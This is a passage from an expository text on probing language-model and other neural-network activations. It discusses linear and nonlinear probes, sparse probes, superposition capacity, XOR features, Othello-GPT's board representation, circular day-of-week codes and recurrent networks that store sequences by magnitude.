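A simple observer can do less of this work itself, so if it succeeds, the information must be in a form that needs little further processing. *Pareto Probing* quotes Alain and Bengio's reasoning that a network's task is to produce a final layer that a linear classifier can use. Hewitt and Liang also found that linear observers can match more complex ones on part of speech with far less memorisation. However, *Pareto Probing* cites an objection by Saphra and Lopez (2019) that training mostly doesn't aim to make information linearly separable in the middle layers, so there is little reason to expect it to be separable there. A simple observer might then miss information that the rest of the network can easily use.

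The strongest available observer is the better choice when missing something would have serious consequences. Suppose Allen's lender wanted to guarantee that nobody could recover an applicant's gender from the model's activations. If a logistic regression failed to recover it, the lender would have little reassurance, because someone else might try a larger network. Failure by the strongest observer would be better evidence, though still not proof. If that observer succeeded, the information would be present in the activations, but by Pimentel and colleagues' argument this may not be evidence of anything the object model has done with the input.

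A third option is to give the observer the same architecture as the part of the object model that reads the layer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, argue that researchers should do this if they care about what a network could use. For a final layer followed by a weighted sum and a softmax, this means a linear observer, and for a layer that feeds into a small network with a hidden layer, it would mean an observer with a hidden layer. The principle gives a reason for choosing a particular level of complexity, instead of treating simplicity as good in itself.

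Pimentel and colleagues applied it to attention heads, the components that let a transformer combine information from different words. For the vectors $r_i$ and $r_j$ of two words, a head computes a score $\alpha_{ij}=(Kr_i)^\top Qr_j$, where $K$ and $Q$ are weight matrices, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights $w_{ij}$. The observer has the same form but starts with random matrices. It gives a dependency tree $A$ the probability

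$$q(A\mid r)=\frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in A}w_{ij}}{\sum_{A'}\prod_{(i,j)\in A'}w_{ij}},$$

where the product runs over the links in the tree and the sum over all possible trees for the sentence. Training adjusts $K$ and $Q$ to make the correct trees more probable.

Using a deep neural network, the researchers estimated that an average English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The observer extracted 28.0 of those bits, or 90%, from the best layer of BERT. It extracted 27.7 bits from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, two related transformers, and far less from an untrained one. A better network might find more than 31.2 bits in the average sentence, which would lower the percentages. When the researchers simplified the observer by forcing $K$ and $Q$ to be equal, as some earlier work had effectively done, the best result fell to 23 bits, so an observer simpler than a real attention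 head had underestimated what a head could read.

An observer that copies BERT's architecture can still learn the task from its labels, because its matrices come from training on labelled trees and not from BERT. Pimentel and colleagues therefore also put the weights from BERT's own attention heads into the formula, and none of the heads produced anything close to the correct trees. The results show that a head of the right design could read most of the tree from BERT's activations, but that no single head in BERT does. BERT may still use sentence structure, since several heads might each use part of the tree.

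## What a linear observer's success says about storage

Allen wrote that a linear observer can be highly accurate only if the object model captures the property "directly" in its activations. This doesn't require a unit, or a small group of units, devoted to the property, because a linear observer scores just as well when every unit carries a little of it. A linear observer can also succeed on combinations of properties that the network had no apparent reason to compute.

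### One unit or all of them

Suppose half of all inputs have some property, and the first unit in a layer of 128 is on average 2.26 standard deviations more active for those inputs. The other 127 units carry only noise. If the noise is bell-shaped, independent across units and equally large in each, a linear observer classifies about 87% of inputs correctly.

Now rotate the activations so that the first unit's old axis points equally along all 128 new ones. This produces the spread code described earlier, in which each unit is more active for inputs with the property by only $2.26/\sqrt{128}=0.2$ standard deviations. A linear observer of the whole layer is still right 87% of the time, because we can rotate its weights $w$ along with each activation vector $h$. For any rotation $R$,

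$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh)=w\cdot h.$$

A penalty on squared weights doesn't separate the two cases either, since a rotation leaves the length of $w$ unchanged.

We can separate them by limiting how many units the observer may use. A $k$-sparse observer is a linear observer with at most $k$ weights that aren't zero. For the two codes above, the best $k$-sparse observers have these accuracies:

| Units the observer may use | Property in one unit | Property spread over 128 units |
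|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 54% |
| 16 | 87% | 66% |
| 64 | 87% | 79% |
| 128 | 87% | 87% |

### Sparse observers of language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, fitted sparse observers to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 yes-or-no properties, including the language of a text, whether it is computer code, and the occupation of a person it mentions. They recorded each feedforward network's units just after the nonlinear function. Because that function acts on each unit separately, rotating the units would change the computation, so single units are more likely to be meaningful there than in the residual stream.

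Choosing the units is difficult because a layer of 4,096 units contains about 11 billion sets of three, and the number of sets grows rapidly with $k$. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the units whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the property. For small $k$, they then used an optimisation algorithm that can prove it has found the best set among those units. For larger $k$, they fitted an observer, dropped the units with the smallest weights, and repeated. They scored the results by F1, which is high for an observer that always predicts the property when the property is common, but they report largely the same results with a balanced measure.

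They found that in early layers, several units together detect a phrase such as "social security", although each unit also responds to many unrelated phrases. In middle layers, some single units seemed to be devoted to broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code. Larger models needed fewer units per property on average. As models grew, some properties gained a unit of their own and others split into narrower properties with separate units, but many showed no clear trend.

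A successful single-unit observer shows that a unit tracks the property on the test data, but not that the unit responds only to that property. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a unit that seems to detect politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, the unit might respond to anything political. If it contains politicians' names and random words, the unit might respond to any person. The observer's errors can help show what the unit represents. A unit that responds to nearly every politician but also to much else may represent something broader, while one that responds only to politicians but misses many of them may represent something narrower. Gurnee and colleagues say their methods can't conclusively establish that a unit responds to only one thing.

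Sparse observers are less useful in the residual stream, where there is no reason to expect properties to line up with units. Researchers often look for better axes with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a long list. But *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation which found that these features don't consistently beat simple linear baselines at predicting properties. Autoencoders also tend to learn different features when their size or random seed changes, so the axes may not belong to the object model.

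Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that many of them do. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few features from one fixed list, and prove that larger autoencoders should then find more of the list, starting with the most common features. In their experiments, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with some 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, which went up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation. Both object models were built to produce text embeddings, so the results may not extend to models that generate text.

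### What an observer's weights mean

Allen looked for important units by drawing a heat map of each linear observer's 384 weights, with one row for each of the object model's three layers. The weights varied widely, and the large ones were scattered across the network. A unit's contribution to the observer's answer depends on the scale of its activations as well as on its weight, but Allen judged contributions from the weights alone.

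More seriously, a unit can have a large weight without carrying any information about the property. In the six film reviews example, the unpenalised regression gave units A and B weights of 1 and −1. A heat map would show them as equally important, although B measures only the length of a review and the regression uses it to cancel the effect of length on A. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) uses a similar toy case to show that the direction of a linear model's weights depends largely on the noise the model has to cancel.

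Haufe and colleagues drew neuroscientists' attention to this problem in 2014 and proposed a way to turn the weights into an activation pattern. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes*, a study that decodes speech from brain recordings, gives their formula as

$$A=\Sigma_x W\,\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}.$$

Here $W$ contains the observer's weights, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is the covariance matrix of the observer's outputs $\hat s$. With only one output, the entry for unit $j$ is

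$$a_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\hat s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)},$$

which measures how much that unit's activation changes, on average, when the observer's output rises by 1.

For the six reviews, multiplying the matrix of squares and products from the ridge regression (without the penalty) by the weights gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}17.5&16\\16&16\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

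After we subtract the average from the observer's outputs, their squares also add up to 1.5, so the pattern is (1, 0). The 0 correctly indicates that B plays no role in representing favourability.

The pattern (1, 0) is also the difference of means we calculated for these reviews. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. It calls the observer's weights a filter, which we can use to detect a concept, but we need the pattern to locate the concept in the activations. If the activations move along $v$ when the concept changes, the best filter is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}v$. The filter and the pattern are only guaranteed to point the same way if the activations vary equally in all directions.

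*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the pattern depends on the weights only through the observer's predictions. Two observers that always make the same predictions therefore have the same pattern, however different their weights. If the predictions are poor, the pattern describes those predictions rather than the property, so *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) advises caution when decoding performance is low. Allen's linear observers for check and for too little material did no better than guessing, so converting their heat maps into patterns wouldn't make them informative.

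### More features than units

If a layer stores more features than it has units, some of their directions must overlap. Storing features this way is called superposition. It can work because most inputs involve only a few features. A sentence about tennis, for example, is rarely also about algebra and French cooking.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish between storing features linearly and being able to read them linearly. In their model, a feature $i$ has a strength $z_i$ and a representation vector $a_i$, and the activations are the sum

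$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{m}z_ia_i.$$

This is linear representation. Linear accessibility also requires a probe vector $b_i$ for each feature, such that $b_i\cdot x$ is close to $z_i$. The observer's output is

$$b_i\cdot x=z_i(b_i\cdot a_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}z_j(b_i\cdot a_j).$$

The first term is the feature the observer is looking for. The second is interference from the other features present in the same input.

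Interference can make a linear observer fail even when the activations still contain all the information. Suppose two units store three features along the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), and each feature is either absent or present with a strength of 1. If at most one feature is present at a time, a linear observer can detect the third feature by checking whether the two activations sum to more than 1.1.

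If two features can be present at once, the first and second together produce (1, 1). The third feature alone produces (0.6, 0.6), which lies on the straight line between (1, 1) and (0, 0), where no feature is present. A weighted sum changes steadily along that line, so a linear observer that detects the third feature at (0.6, 0.6) must also detect it at one of the ends, where it is absent. No linear observer can therefore read this feature without mistakes. But the seven possible combinations all produce different activation vectors, so a nonlinear observer can identify every one.

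In this example, Allen's reasoning from observer complexity would give the wrong answer. The third feature needs a nonlinear observer, but the network stores it in the simplest way possible, by adding a fixed vector to the activations.

### The cost of reading features linearly

Garg and colleagues calculated how many units a layer needs to store $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are present at once. If the decoder may be nonlinear, earlier results on compressed sensing show that a number of order $k\log(m/k)$ is enough. If every feature must be linearly readable, the number has to be at least of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$, and order $k^2\log m$ is enough. These expressions leave out constant factors, so they tell us how the number of units grows but not its actual size. With a million features, doubling $k$ from 20 to 40 has these effects:

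| Decoding | Order of the number of units | Effect of doubling $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, sufficient | $k\log(m/k)$ | 1.9 times as many |
| Linear, necessary | $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ | 3.0 times as many |
| Linear, sufficient | $k^2\log m$ | 4 times as many |

Adding features increases $k^2\log m$ much less than allowing more of them to be active at once. Going from a million features to a billion raises it by only half.

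The proof that order $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough gives each feature a random direction and uses that same vector to read the feature. To keep the observer's error below $\epsilon$ when $k$ features are present, each pair of directions should overlap by less than $\epsilon/k$. Every pair of random directions in $d$ dimensions overlaps by less than $\mu$ once $d$ is of order $(\log m)/\mu^2$. Setting $\mu=\epsilon/k$ gives $d$ of order $(k^2\log m)/\epsilon^2$.

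The lower bound starts from the table of all the overlaps $b_i\cdot a_j$. Each feature's overlap with its own observer must be close to 1, and the other overlaps should be close to 0. A table close to this ideal is known to have high rank, but the table's rank can't exceed the number of units. With too few units, some observer must have sizeable overlaps with at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these shift its output in the same direction, so an input that contains those $k$ features will produce too large an error.

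The bounds are for the worst case, since they require linear decoding to work for every possible combination of $k$ features, whereas an observer's score is an average over a dataset. If the directions are random and the $k$ features present are unrelated, their interference partly cancels, and its typical size is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With $k = 20$ features present and $d = 4{,}096$ units, that is 0.07, far too little to turn a 0 into a 1. For typical inputs of this kind, the number of units needed grows roughly in proportion to $k$, even with linear decoding. Real features often occur together, so their interference may cancel less well.

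Garg and colleagues also show that adding a constant to the linear observer's output and then applying an increasing function such as ReLU doesn't slow the growth in the number of units required. The same limit therefore applies to single units in the next layer. Because that layer has a limited number of units, it can't pick out an enormous number of stored features one by one. The researchers leave open how several layers together could use that many features.

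A feature's representation vector and probe vector can point in very different directions. In the film review example, the activations are the sum of favourability times (1, 0) and length times (1, 1). The probe vector for favourability is (1, −1), which works because it is perpendicular to the direction for length. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which each feature's two vectors are nearly at right angles, while all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction. This is only possible if the vectors are long. If every vector has a length close to 1 and the error is small, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide. We therefore can't infer the direction in which the network stores a property from an observer's weights, unless we know more about the other features in the layer.

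### Why properties become linearly readable

The capacity results show that a layer has room for many linearly readable features, but they don't explain why training would produce them. One explanation is that the rest of the network needs features to be linearly readable. Saurez and colleagues note that attention heads pass on information through linear maps, and that a transformer's output layer is also linear. They prove that if such a linear interface can decode a feature in every context, information about that feature lies in the same subspace in every context. But the theorem assumes that the feature is linearly decodable, so it can't explain how the feature became so.

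To test the explanation more directly, they trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear output layer. The transformer reached about 95% accuracy on validation examples, while a linear observer of the same activations reached only about 20%. Guessing would give about 1%, so the linear observer could still partly read the answer. It succeeded in the runs where the transformer arranged its numbers in a circle.

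A network with a nonlinear output layer can therefore leave its answer in a form that linear observers can't fully read, but it doesn't always do so. This experiment tested only the network's own answer, which an ordinary linear output layer has to be able to read. It is weaker evidence about middle layers, or about properties that the network was never trained to output.

Training data may also affect whether a model represents a relation linearly. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Merullo and colleagues (2025) that took relations such as the one between a country and its capital, and looked for a single linear map from the activations for the first item to those for the second. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, such maps tended to exist when the two items often appeared together in the training data. There was a map for countries and capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, which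 appear together less often. Earlier work had found the same contrast in a model that had learned both relations well, so the difference wasn't simply between known and unknown facts. Lee and colleagues caution that it isn't yet clear whether frequency causes the linear structure or other factors contribute.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, explain linear readability by the way networks combine content with position. If a network simply added up one vector for each word, "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would have the same activations. Zhang and McCoy propose that it instead binds each word, or filler, to a role such as subject or object. If $f_i$ is a filler's vector and $r_i$ the vector for its role, the sentence becomes

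$$\sum_i f_i r_i^\top,$$

which a linear map then turns into activations. To recover the subject, one multiplies the sum by a vector $u$ that gives 1 with the subject's role vector and 0 with the others. Every term except the subject's then disappears. This step is linear, so a linear observer can do it.

They tested this by fitting the formula to the activations of several networks. For recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, the formula explained an average of about 94% of the variation in activations. When they replaced the real activations with the formula's, the networks still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. For sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", the formula explained over 90% of the variation in three embedding models and over 60% in three language models.

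Zhang and McCoy then calculated linear observers' weights from the fitted formula. The resulting observers largely matched ordinary trained ones, and did badly on the same positions in the number sequences. This is good evidence that the formula describes what linear observers read. However, they supplied the formula with the word that filled each role, and the sentences used only one template, five verbs and 77 occupations. The results also don't explain why training leads to this structure.

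A linear observer can also fail when a sum of vectors describes the activations well. In some of the recurrent networks, linear observers couldn't fully recover the number at every position. Yet the formula that treats the activations as a sum of vectors, one for each number in each position, preserved almost everything the network needed to reproduce the whole sequence.

### One model, one layer, one property, one dataset

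Since none of these explanations covers every case, linear readability has to be tested case by case. Lee and colleagues turn their requirement to name the model, location, property and dataset into a formal definition. Let $\mathrm{emb}(x)$ be the activations of one model at one location for input $x$, $y(x)$ the property's correct label, and $\mathcal D$ the distribution of inputs. The property is linearly represented there if some weights $W$ and constant $b$ satisfy

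$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\ell\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}(x)+b,\ y(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\ell$ is a chosen measure of error and $\varepsilon$ a chosen tolerance.

Guessing can satisfy this definition if the property is rare, as with Allen's definition of denotation, so the tolerance has to be stricter than what guessing achieves.

The choice of property can determine whether a linear observer succeeds. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear observers that distinguished white stones from black ones were right only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy reached 99% when the labels instead distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's. A researcher who tried only the first set of labels might have concluded that the network stores the board nonlinearly.

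The dataset can matter just as much. Adding and subtracting GloVe word vectors solved 75% of one set of analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", but less than 30% of a larger set.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish forming a representation from using it. The inequality concerns only formation, meaning whether the network's processing makes the property linearly readable. Showing that the network uses the representation requires an intervention.

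### Readable combinations without an obvious purpose

Even a strong result on formation doesn't show that computing the property serves a purpose in the network. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Marks discusses the claim that if a language model makes two features linearly readable, their exclusive-or (true when exactly one of them is present) tends to be linearly readable too. Marks found the claim implausible and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported it.

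The result is surprising because a linear observer that can read two features can't necessarily read their exclusive-or. If a network stores features $a$ and $b$ along separate directions, a linear observer can read "both" and "at least one" by choosing a suitable cutoff. But no straight line separates the exclusive-or, so for a linear observer to read it, the activations must also vary along a third direction that depends on the combination of $a$ and $b$.

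The network may compute these combinations because they are useful, but for arbitrary features it is hard to see why it would need most of them. Twenty features have 190 exclusive-ors of two features and more than a million of two or more. Marks's post therefore also considers whether networks represent exclusive-ors as a side effect of other computations.

Such a side effect can arise very easily. Suppose the network has a unit $c$ that computes ReLU$(a+b-1)$, which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Then

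$$a\oplus b=a+b-2c,$$

where $\oplus$ stands for the exclusive-or. A linear observer can read the exclusive-or perfectly, although the network computed only "both". Many other nonlinear functions of the two features would do as well, since four points that don't lie in one plane can be linearly separated in any way we like. One of the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggests that this happens when features share units. A unit that responds to both features may be close to saturation when $b$ is present, so that adding $a$ changes its output less. The network's representation of $a$ then depends slightly on $b$, and this dependence may be enough for an observer to detect.

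The Othello network seems to be an exception. Whether a stone is black is the exclusive-or of whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether white is about to move. Linear observers could read the first feature from the network's activations, and the network probably represents the second as well, since the players normally alternate. But linear observers did poorly at reading a stone's colour. So a linear observer cannot always read the exclusive-or of two readable features well.

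When an exclusive-or is readable as a side effect, the observer may need unusually large weights. In the example above, if $c$ were only 0.1 when both features were present, its weight would have to be −20 instead of −2. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found something similar in a toy network with four classes of units, and gives the weights a linear observer can apply to their outputs to read either a basic feature or an exclusive-or. The weight vector for the exclusive-or is about 2.4 times as long as the one for the basic feature, so a penalty on squared weights would be nearly six times as large.

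This may explain why observers trained to read a basic feature often learn that feature even when the training data don't require it. If $b$ is absent from every training example, $a$ and $a\oplus b$ have identical labels, so only the penalty favors $a$. A researcher who finds that a property is linearly readable can compare it with arbitrary combinations of other properties at the same layer, measuring how well the same observer reads them and how large its weights have to be. If the property is no easier to read than those combinations, it could be a side effect too.

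## When only a nonlinear observer succeeds

If a nonlinear observer succeeds where a linear one fails, Allen infers that the activations capture the property but that no set of units denotes it linearly. This follows from the definitions but doesn't explain why the linear observer failed. The researcher may have tested for the wrong variable, which the network doesn't encode but which is easy to compute from a variable it does encode. The property may fill several dimensions, so that a single weighted sum can't capture it. The network may use a code that weighted sums can't decode at all. Or the layer may contain only the components of the property, which the observer then combined. These explanations can overlap, but they require different tests.

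### Othello-GPT and the wrong variable

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs flip to the player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one. Its training data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board, yet its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from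 the training data.

Li and colleagues then fitted observers to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. They used 64 separate nonlinear observers, one per square, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). Linear observers got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer of the model, but observers with one hidden layer brought the error down to 1.7%. On an untrained copy of the model, adding the hidden layer only reduced the error from 27% to about 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

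The linear observers of the trained model scored between 77% and 80%, but they had learned almost nothing about colour. About 53% of the squares were empty, and Li and colleagues note that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves so far. An observer that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of the time.

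Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same trained model with the labels mentioned earlier, "mine" for the discs of the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's, which made the board linearly readable. The table gives the range of accuracies across layers in both papers:

| Observer and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
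|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 77–80% | 62–75% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 89–98% | 63–99% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | Not tested | 91–99.6% |

The 62% and 63% come from the vectors that enter the first layer, which Li and colleagues left out. Nanda and colleagues list the 91% in the same column, but it probably comes from the first layer's output. The vectors that enter the layer depend only on the latest move and its position in the game, which isn't enough to reconstruct a board, so the 91% can hardly come from them. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same series of accuracies, starting at 90.8%, and finds that a linear observer succeeds even on a one-layer Othello-GPT.

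Nanda and colleagues also report accuracies of 34–37% for linear observers of an untrained model. Always answering "empty" would presumably score higher, so something seems wrong with this baseline. Li and colleagues found a more believable 71–73% for the same kind of baseline, although they used the black and white labels.

The labels matter because a disc's colour is an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A nonlinear observer can combine these two facts, but the network would gain little from doing so. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's own. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

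A researcher could have found this mistake without guessing the right labels. On black's turns, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, so a linear observer fitted only to those turns should read colour well, as should one fitted only to white's turns. If a linear observer fails on a whole dataset but succeeds on each part after we split it by another variable, the meaning of the activations probably switches with that variable. The same test would work for Allen's imagined video network, with one observer for bright scenes and another for dark ones.

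Both groups also tested how editing the activations changed the model's predictions. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear observer classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. For boards that can't arise in legal play, the average was 0.06. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations and averaged 0.10 errors. When they added the "empty" direction to erase a disc, they averaged 0.02.

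These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the board information, but they don't show whether the code is linear. The intervention based on the nonlinear observer worked almost as well as the one based on the linear observer, even though a linear direction was available.

Whether a code counts as linear can also depend on which quantities we use to describe the world. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly. Since Newton's law uses squared distance, that may be the more natural quantity for describing the network.

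### Days of the week on a circle

A property can also defeat a single weighted sum because it has more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle in their activations, and the months around another. To find such a circle, they number the days $n=0$ to 6 and fit a linear observer with two outputs to the targets

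$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{7}\right).$$

This works well, but reading the day's number from the same two outputs does not. The best linear prediction, by least squares, is

$$\hat n=3-\cos\frac{2\pi n}{7}-2.08\sin\frac{2\pi n}{7},$$

which gives these values if Monday is 0:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
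| Best linear prediction | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

The linear prediction of the day's number explains 66% of the variation but puts Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday. These errors occur because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but have the most distant numbers. A nonlinear observer can recover the number exactly by computing the angle.

A linear observer can still identify the day if it has a separate output for each one. The score for day $k$ can be $\cos(2\pi k/7)$ times the first coordinate plus $\sin(2\pi k/7)$ times the second, which is highest when the day is $k$. A linear observer can also read a yes-or-no property if the days that have it are consecutive. A straight line can separate the weekend from the other days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. When a linear observer fails to predict a number, it is therefore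 worth fitting one output per value, or a sine and cosine with a plausible period, before concluding that the code is nonlinear.

This arithmetic applies only to the circle. Activations for the seven days may also differ along other dimensions of the layer, and if their seven average vectors are in general position in six or more dimensions, a weighted sum can assign them any numbers. The difficulty would then appear only with an observer restricted to a few dimensions, such as the five principal components that Engels and colleagues used.

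They also tested whether the models use the circle. On 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers moved the activations to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with an average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as copying the whole layer from a question about the other day.

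Researchers disagree about whether to call such a feature linear because they define the word differently, though they agree that a linear observer can read the two coordinates. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Not all language model features are linear*. Engels and colleagues now explain that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a small linear subspace, but that it does not lie along one direction, as a stricter definition requires. Lee and colleagues still list it as a counterexample to the claim that networks represent every feature linearly.

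### A ring or seven separate points

Two 2026 papers changed what we can infer from these circles. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" move the activations slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

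Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activations halfway round the ring to the next day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. They also made an equally large change along a direction outside the plane of the ring, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", and this moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely in dimensions outside that plane.

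They also moved the activations steadily around the ring at an early layer. The output changed little near each day's position and quickly between days, as if the ring consisted of seven separate states. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes, but they intervened close to the output, where few layers remain to turn a gradual change into a sudden one.

An observer fitted to the sine and cosine couldn't have revealed this difference, because it is trained on only seven distinct labels and produces a value for any point between them, whether or not the network ever uses that region. Gupta and colleagues caution that it isn't fully clear what low sensitivity to changes in activations means. They also note that days are discrete, so colours or other continuous properties might behave differently.

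*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents August on a circle of 12 months. It had combined the two inputs at layer 18, but at the final position in the text, the researchers couldn't reliably find the answer's circle until layers 22 to 25. One might not expect this delay if the model found the answer by rotating the circle six places.

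The researchers found a different variable at layer 18, the ordinary sum 6 + 8 = 14. They fitted linear observers on plain additions to predict the sine and cosine of the sum, and these observers recovered it with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The same observers also found the sum in questions about months. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from a month question into an addition problem, the model often answered with the sum. For "twenty months after October" and other questions the model had answered incorrectly, the correct sum still appeared in 63% of cases.

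A researcher who looked only for a circle of months would have missed the answer at layer 18, just as Li and colleagues missed the linear code for the Othello board. Moving the activations towards another sum also changed the model's answers as expected, but the change had to be ten times larger than the natural signal. This suggests that these observers didn't capture everything that later layers use.

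### Storing a sequence by magnitude

In some networks, changing the labels doesn't help. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single activation vector, so the vector after the last symbol has to contain the whole sequence. There were 30 possible symbols, and the networks had 48 to 1,024 units. Even the smallest network repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

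The researchers first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own subspace, a group of dimensions that held only that position's symbol. To test this, they searched for a rotation of the activations and an assignment of the rotated dimensions to positions. They then copied one position's dimensions from one sequence to another and checked whether the network repeated the sequence with the right symbols changed. When this failed on smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Pairs might help because the network receives each symbol it produces as its next input, and could use that symbol to look up the one that follows.

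| Hypothesis | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A magnitude for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Neither kind of subspace worked for the two smallest network sizes. The search could have been the problem, so Csordás and colleagues also tried it on equally small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as input, and it succeeded.

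The explanation came from the networks' gates, which control how much each new symbol changes the activations. In a large network, different units closed their gates at different times, so each position had its own units. In a small network, all the gates closed gradually together, which meant that each symbol entered the same units at a smaller scale than the one before. If $e(i_j)$ is the vector for the symbol at position $j$, the final activations are roughly

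$$h=\sum_j \gamma^{\,j}\,e(i_j),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. The network reads the largest contribution first, subtracts it, reads the next largest, and so on. Csordás and colleagues compare the process to peeling an onion.

A single unit is enough to show why a linear observer fails. Suppose the unit encodes three symbols, each + or −, by adding or subtracting 1 for the first, 0.5 for the second and 0.25 for the third. Its activation ranges from 1.75 for "+++" to −1.75 for "−−−". A linear observer can read the first symbol, which is + whenever the activation is above zero. The second symbol is + at 1.75 and 1.25, − at 0.75 and 0.25, + again at −0.25 and −0.75, and − at −1.25 and −1.75, so no single cutoff classifies more than six of the eight sequences correctly. The third symbol alternates from one value to the next, and the best cutoff classifies only five correctly.

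The third row of the table shows a test of this explanation. To replace a symbol, the researchers subtracted its vector and added the new symbol's vector, both multiplied by a scale that depended on the position. This worked in 83% to 95% of cases. When they removed most of the scale's dependence on position, accuracy fell to 21%. The intervention also worked on the large networks, where each position has its own subspace, so its success alone doesn't show that a network stores symbols by magnitude. For the small networks, that conclusion also depends on the failure of the other two hypotheses.

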